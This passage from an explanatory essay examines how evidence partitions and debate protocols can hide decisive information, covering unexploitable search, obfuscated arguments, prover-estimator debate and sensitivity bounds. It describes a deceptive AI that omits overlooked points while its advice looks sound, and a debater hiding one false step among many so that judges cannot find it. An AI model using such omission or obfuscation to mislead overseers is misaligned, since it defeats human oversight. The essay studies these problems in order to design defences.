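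This hardness doesn't apply to hiding the valve records. A manager who already knows which three records explain the leak only has to keep them apart, whereas a chair has to search because the outcome depends on the combined effect of many votes.

### Unexploitable search

An instruction to make 20 coherent clusters of 50 has an enormous number of good solutions, so an organiser can pick one that suits them and still do the task well. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses this problem for AI systems. Its example is a deceptive system that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. Each piece of advice looks good, so a reward for good advice doesn't discourage these omissions.

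The proposed remedy is to make the system choose at random among good solutions, by training it in a game between two players:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs as bad.
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the test.
3. If the test doesn't label her output as bad, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output of similar quality that the test doesn't label as bad.

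Alice can't safely favour any one kind of output, because Bob might have chosen a test against it. If she has unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among all the high-quality outputs. The proposal then assumes that every bad output has a good one of similar quality near it, and concludes that at least half of Alice's outputs will be good.

For the partition, Alice would be the organiser, and Bob's test might be whether all the seal records and supplier notices are in different clusters. One of the main difficulties with the idea is that it is generally hard to sample uniformly from all good solutions to a task such as writing software. The partition avoids this difficulty because anyone can shuffle 1,000 records. But if the clusters must also be coherent, the difficulty returns, because the organiser must then sample only from coherent partitions.

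How much a random choice helps depends on how common bad partitions are. In the majority example with 25 supporting items, a random choice almost never gives the minority a win. For the valve records, more than 400 partitions fail to bring all three together for each one that does. The assumption about nearby good solutions still holds, since moving two records into the third one's cluster and two others out turns a bad partition into a good one and hardly affects coherence. But hundreds of bad partitions can be turned into the same good one, so it doesn't follow that half the choices are good. Choosing at random removes the manager's control over the partition, but not the ordinary loss from separating related records.

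The proposal is also untested. Its researchers say they would be fairly confident in the method if it could take a model that had learned to write insecure code and return its rate of security flaws to normal. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that if Bob's tests focus on bad behaviour, he can also use their opposites, which would reward Alice for behaving badly about half the time. The reply was that good behaviour is already close to a random choice among good solutions, so Bob would gain little from such tests. The same reader preferred penalising a system for departing from what a careful person would have done. For a partition, this would mean comparing the AI's clusters with a human organiser's, which requires a human who can organise the corpus and has no stake in the result.

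### Fixing the corpus before a random draw

An organiser can get most of the benefit of randomness by listing every record, publishing a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the list, and then shuffling the records using a number nobody could have predicted. For example, each side can commit to a secret number before either reveals theirs, and the sum of the two numbers can determine the shuffle. If either side picks its number at random, neither can steer the result. Everyone must also agree in advance to use the first draw, or the private reshuffling described above becomes possible again.

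Drawing the clusters at random takes almost no effort, but reviewers then have to work with clusters of unrelated records. When items overlap in value, random partitions have better guarantees than arbitrary ones. Valve records that the draw separates stay separated unless the inquiry also uses repeated rounds or follow-up searches.

An interested party can change the result by choosing where to put evidence that arrives after the draw. Suppose 35 of the 81 items support the pump explanation, giving it a majority in three of the nine clusters and four out of nine items in two others. Adding two supporting items to each of those two clusters raises its share there to six out of eleven. The explanation then has a majority in five clusters, although only 39 of the 85 items support it. Assigning each late item to a random cluster prevents this targeting. Repeating the whole draw is safer if there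 are many late items, but it requires another full reading.

### Giving the opponent a say

Letting the opponent choose the clusters gives that power to someone who may also have a stake in the result. A limited right to amend the clusters is safer. The rigged majority of 25 items has no margin, so letting the opponent swap one supporting item in a winning cluster for an opposing item in a losing one changes the result to 5 to 4 against. However, a dishonest opponent could just as easily use one swap to overturn a close but honest result.

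A right to add clusters is harder to abuse, because an added cluster can bring records together but can't separate them. An opponent who has found the three valve records could request a cluster containing only those. Ten extra clusters of 50 would increase the reading by half. The judge should use the extra reports to find connections and not count them as votes, since otherwise the opponent could win by requesting ten favourable clusters.

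This defence works only if the opponent knows what to look for or can search the whole corpus. It may also turn up convincing coincidences, so both sides should have the same right to add clusters.

### Testing the conclusion under other partitions

An inquiry can also require a conclusion to hold under several partitions. With 35 supporting items out of 81, the minority wins a single random partition 2.9% of the time, but it wins three independent ones about once in 40,000 times. Using three partitions takes three full readings instead of one, and the interested party must not be able to choose the partitions.

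Requiring partitions to agree suits conclusions that depend on the general balance of the evidence. In the leak case, it would almost always rule out an explanation that reviewers can find only when all three valve records are together. One partition is enough to raise that possibility, and the judge can then check the three records directly. In the comparison of seal batches, disagreement between partitions is useful because it prompts the judge to ask why temperature matters, but it doesn't alone settle which partition to trust.

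An auditor can apply the same idea after the verdict. If reviewers recorded which side each item supports, a program can reshuffle the 81 items 10,000 times in seconds and recount the verdicts. With 25 supporting items, almost certainly none of the shuffles would give the minority a win, so the original partition can't plausibly have been random. If the reports are written summaries instead, reviewers must reread the whole corpus for each reshuffle.

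A result can depend on an unusual partition without any manipulation. Sorting by topic also produces clusters that a random shuffle almost never would, so a sensible organiser who put the three valve records in one file would fail the same test. The audit can also miss real manipulation. If the manager deliberately separated the valve records, nearly every random repartition would separate them too, so the auditor would find the verdict of "no cause found" stable.

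### Control over what enters the corpus

All these defences apply only to records that reach the inquiry. If the supplier's notice never does, no partition can put it in the same cluster as the other two records. On the figures used earlier, the probability of the right explanation then never rises above 9%.

Adding irrelevant records can have a similar effect, and to the opponent it would look like unusually thorough disclosure. A larger corpus needs more shuffles, and each one takes longer. If someone pads the corpus from 1,000 records to 2,000 and clusters stay at 50 records each, reaching the same confidence takes about four times as much reading for a pair and eight times for a triple.

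The organiser can reduce both problems by recording who supplied each item and when, letting both sides submit records, and asking third parties for their own copies. Another customer of the seal supplier, for instance, should have received the same notice about batch B. A gap in serial numbers can reveal a missing record, but not an inspection that nobody wrote down.

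## The link to the obfuscated-arguments problem

A manager who sorts the records controls which facts a reviewer can connect. A debater who splits an argument into parts has a similar power, because the split determines where the opponent has to look for a mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can use this power to defend an answer that both debaters know is false.

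### A flaw that neither debater can find

In an *obfuscated argument*, a debater supports a false answer with many plausible steps. At least one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which.

In the standard example, Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

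If she uses ten ranges and stops at the square root, exactly one of her ten claims is false. Bob can only guess which range to dispute. If he guesses wrong, everything Alice says from then on is true, and she wins. Otherwise, she splits that range into ten smaller ones. It takes about 300 splits to reach a single number that a judge could check, and Bob would have to guess right every time.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always name the half that Alice had miscounted only because he could count the primes in each half himself. The original theory of debate assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power, which would also let them find the factors.

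If the judge rules against Bob whenever he fails to find a flaw, Alice will win with her false claim. Ruling against any argument that might have a hidden flaw would let a dishonest Bob defeat every long, honest argument. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, two debaters who disagree about whether a mistake is likely, and a series of checks that almost always find nothing wrong.

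Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would defeat debate. The proof that the fast test works is fairly short, so Bob could persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be easy to find, while a factor would be hard to find. They worry about questions where the honest argument is as long and fragile as the dishonest one.

They also give a method for hiding a flaw. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first part is wrong, and if A is true, the second part is wrong. She can split both parts again in the same way to get four parts. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 parts, and only one is false.

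The researchers had hoped that debaters could establish the truth of an enormous argument by examining only a small part of it. They now think a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would have a fair chance of finding any flaw. So the argument must either be fairly small or remain correct unless it has many flaws.

### What the human debates showed

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while testing debate with people. Debaters who knew physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who didn't. To qualify, a judge had to correctly answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

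Dishonest debaters at first relied on evasion and ambiguity. In a debate about melting icebergs, for example, one used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The researchers wrote new rules against such tactics, but found none that dealt with obfuscation. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The flaws in their published examples seemed hard to find without checking every step.

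The honest arguments were also long. The researchers published two that had around 30 steps each, even with less than half of the argument written out. For the honest debater to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Barnes and Christiano published example arguments but no measurement of how often obfuscation defeats honest debaters. A reader who asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts was told that they hadn't done so systematically. In 2021, Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that they had come up with a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. She still believed that it made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped.

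### A false part or a missing connection

None of these papers discusses partitioned evidence, so the comparison between the two problems is an inference from how each one works.

If Alice denies that the plant's records explain the leak, and gives one sub-claim for each of the 20 clusters, all her sub-claims are true. Even with unlimited time and computing power, Bob could examine every cluster and find no false sub-claim. With the same resources, he could find the false sub-claim in the factoring debate.

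| | Obfuscated argument | Decisive set split between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims | At least one is false | All may be true |
| Step from sub-claims to conclusion | Valid | Invalid |
| Result of checking every sub-claim | Reveals the flaw | Reveals nothing |
| Usual origin | A debater's choice of how to split the argument | Any grouping that separates the items, including an honest one |
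| What could help | More checks, or an argument that tolerates errors | Reading across clusters, or disputing the step that combines the reports |

The theory of debate generally assumes that the combining step is sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires an aggregator that gives the right answer whenever all the sub-answers are right, and assumes that a person can easily check this. A debater who proposes a split that fails the check loses at once. Alice's 20 sub-claims should fail it, but a judge who hasn't thought about combinations might find it obvious that if no cluster contains the cause, the corpus doesn't either.

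Barnes and Christiano met a related problem, in which a debater's claims are each correct but together misleading. The honest debater had to dispute one claim and couldn't win by disputing any of them. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round, asking which overall answer is better given the answers so far. The opponent can dispute the answer to that question instead of one of the claims, which is called a *meta-debate*.

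In the leak inquiry, a meta-debate would let Bob attack the combining step. He wins if he has found the three valve records, but if he has read only the reports, he can only say that the clusters might hide a combination. Alice can respond by adding a claim for each combination of clusters, saying that it hides no such combination of records. One of these new claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. This repair to the combining step therefore turns the partition problem into an obfuscated argument.

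### Debating with probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, is an attempt to let Bob win without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have him state how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and it is Alice who has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
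3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. If these figures imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process with it. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new figures.

Bob gains whatever Alice loses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, so she has an incentive to give the right answer.

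In the factoring debate, Bob says there is no chance that the number is prime. When Alice lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be it. He therefore gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. His figures are consistent because every combination he allows includes one false claim.

Alice now has to pick a range. Suppose she says that Bob's estimate of 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, her claim about that range is true, so his estimate was 10 points too low and she gains 10. One time in ten, the claim is false, so his estimate was 90 points too high and she loses 90. On average she gains nothing. She could do better only by knowing where the factor is, and the proof assumes that Bob has access to the same knowledge. In an online discussion of the protocol, Irving accepted that Alice might win with arguments Bob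 couldn't handle if she were a stronger or very different model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over the questions asked, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low without using much more computation than she does. However, their bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 8<sup>*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. For 20 sub-claims this factor is about 10<sup>18</sup>, so the debaters would have to split Alice's claim about the 20 clusters in several stages, with fewer sub-claims in each.

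The protocol must also let an honest Alice win, which requires a further condition. Suppose she gives a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob says that her conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, which is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Alice therefore gains almost nothing, whichever step she picks.

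The protocol rules this out by requiring arguments to be *stable*. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. In the 1,000-step argument, errors of 0.001 change the conclusion's probability by 1, so ρ is 1,000. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest Alice who loses points early can recover them once Bob has to tell the truth or face the judge.

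If Alice has no sufficiently stable argument, she loses on average even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, and they concede that the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. Three researchers who later joined the project found an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint, which arose because the preprint defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones. The 2026 version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim.

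Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof, for the original version, that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the basic claims. A judge would therefore need a reason to believe the evidence is independent, which can be hard to establish when, for example, ten papers rely on the same theory.

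### Measuring how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers could reverse her conclusion. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches something a person can check.

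The measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is mathematically equivalent to the ρ in the definition of stability. A *block* is any set of sub-claims whose answers, if they were all wrong, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the sensitivity:

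ρ = min Σ<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub>, where Σ<sub>i in B</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every block B

Bob then picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*<sub>i</sub>/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a block, so their total weight is at least 1. He therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 4. If he checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. But if she says only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong answer is enough to reverse the majority. Each of the 50 then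 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

If the debate has *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, so catching it reliably takes on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates. The table shows the effect for 99 sub-claims at each of three levels.

| Alice's answers at each level | Errors needed to reverse the conclusion | ρ | ρ<sup>3</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 true, majority needed | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
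| 50 of 99 true, majority needed | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 true, all needed | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Running the debate about 175 times would give 95% confidence in the first case. In the last case, random checking is no better than examining the whole tree.

This guarantee doesn't require the errors to be independent. If all 66 papers are wrong for the same reason, any paper Bob picks will be wrong, although the judge still has to recognise the error from that paper alone.

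The new protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for every question instead of on average, and each debater's honest strategy is best whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob may need a different strategy for each dishonest strategy Alice might use.

It needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements, and the paper proves that this is close to the best possible. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, which can be learned about only by asking for individual judgements. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. Then any method that gives the wrong answer with probability at most δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgements. With one level, ρ of 50 and a 5% error rate, that is 45 judgements. Doing better would require information about how the judgements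 relate to one another, or some other assumption that the proof does not make.

### Twenty clusters and 1,350 claims

These results make it possible to calculate how hard it is to defend the claim that nothing in the plant's records explains the leak. Alice's original argument had 20 sub-claims, one for each cluster. To allow for explanations that span two or three clusters, she has to add a claim for each of the 190 pairs of clusters and each of the 1,140 triples:

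20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

Each added claim is that no decisive set has items in all the clusters named. If the valve records are the only decisive set, the claim about the three clusters that contain them is the only false one of the 1,350.

Since all the claims must hold, ρ is 1,350, and a random check finds the false claim with probability 1/1,350, or about 0.07%. Finding it with 95% confidence would take about 4,040 independent random checks, so going through the list once would be quicker. By the lower bound, any method that relies only on separate judgements of these claims needs at least 1,215 judgements to keep the error rate to 5%. If the agreed limit on ρ were 10, the October protocol would reject Alice's argument immediately, even if the records contained no explanation.

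Arranging the claims in levels doesn't help. If Alice always splits a claim in two, ρ is 2 at each level, but she needs 11 levels to reach 1,350 claims, and 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048. Her list is also incomplete. Explanations that span four clusters would add 4,845 claims, and covering every combination of the 20 clusters would take 1,048,575 claims.

The practical difficulty of checking the claims depends on who checks them. Most of the 1,350 claims concern 150 records each, so checking them all means reading 191,000 records, counting repeats. At 1,000 tokens a record, AI reviewers would read 191 million tokens, which a serious inquiry could probably afford. A person who spent five minutes on each record would need about 15,900 hours.

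If the judge can look at only three records at a time, the debaters have to split the claims further. There are 125,000 ways to pick one record from each of three clusters of 50, so Bob would have about one chance in 169 million of reaching the valve records if he picked a combination of clusters at random and then a random record from each.

Reading more clusters together is a better way to search. A random half of the clusters has a 10.5% chance of including all three relevant ones. With 27 readings of 500 records each, or 13,500 records in total, the chance that at least one reading includes the valve records is 95%. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it treats the claims as separate questions, but one reading of ten clusters tests 175 of them at once. However, the method works only if the reader can notice a link between three records among 500.

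By the same measure, the right explanation is much easier to defend. It needs only three sub-claims, one for each valve record, so ρ is 3.

### Barnes's objection

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in 2025, Barnes praised the technical work in the comments but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020, and that the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, was a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

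Barnes explained that an evaluator could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long. She also pointed out that the stability condition, as she understood it, excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

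Irving agreed with her overall assessment. He said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more debates with human participants and datasets designed to test for obfuscation. He added that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that Alice must know the answers to her own sub-claims. The announcement states that the work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments.

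Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, was more impressed. He argued that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should see it as significant progress if the problem only prevents some true answers from winning and no longer lets false ones win. This is an advantage where accepting a false claim is dangerous.

The later results mostly support Barnes. The corrected definition of stability allows arguments in which every step must hold, but ρ then equals the number of steps, so the debaters save nothing over checking them all. The lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that any method that relies only on separate human judgements has the same difficulty.

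Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument. A protocol might also be able to recognise when debaters understand a subject well enough to find any flaw in an argument. The primality test is an example, since mathematicians have concepts that let them check the steps of its proof quickly.

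*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to do the latter. When Alice splits a problem into parts, Bob may challenge her to solve a related problem in which he has secretly planted the solution. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which range contains a factor of the product. If she can't answer, the judge has little reason to trust her claims that other ranges contain none. According to the post, the approach works in some examples and fails in others.

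On a corpus, this would work much like planting known decisive sets in old cases, except that Bob would hide an invented set in a copy of the current records. If Alice found it, this would support her claim only for similar sets, so Bob would have to make the invented records as unremarkable as a routine seal change.
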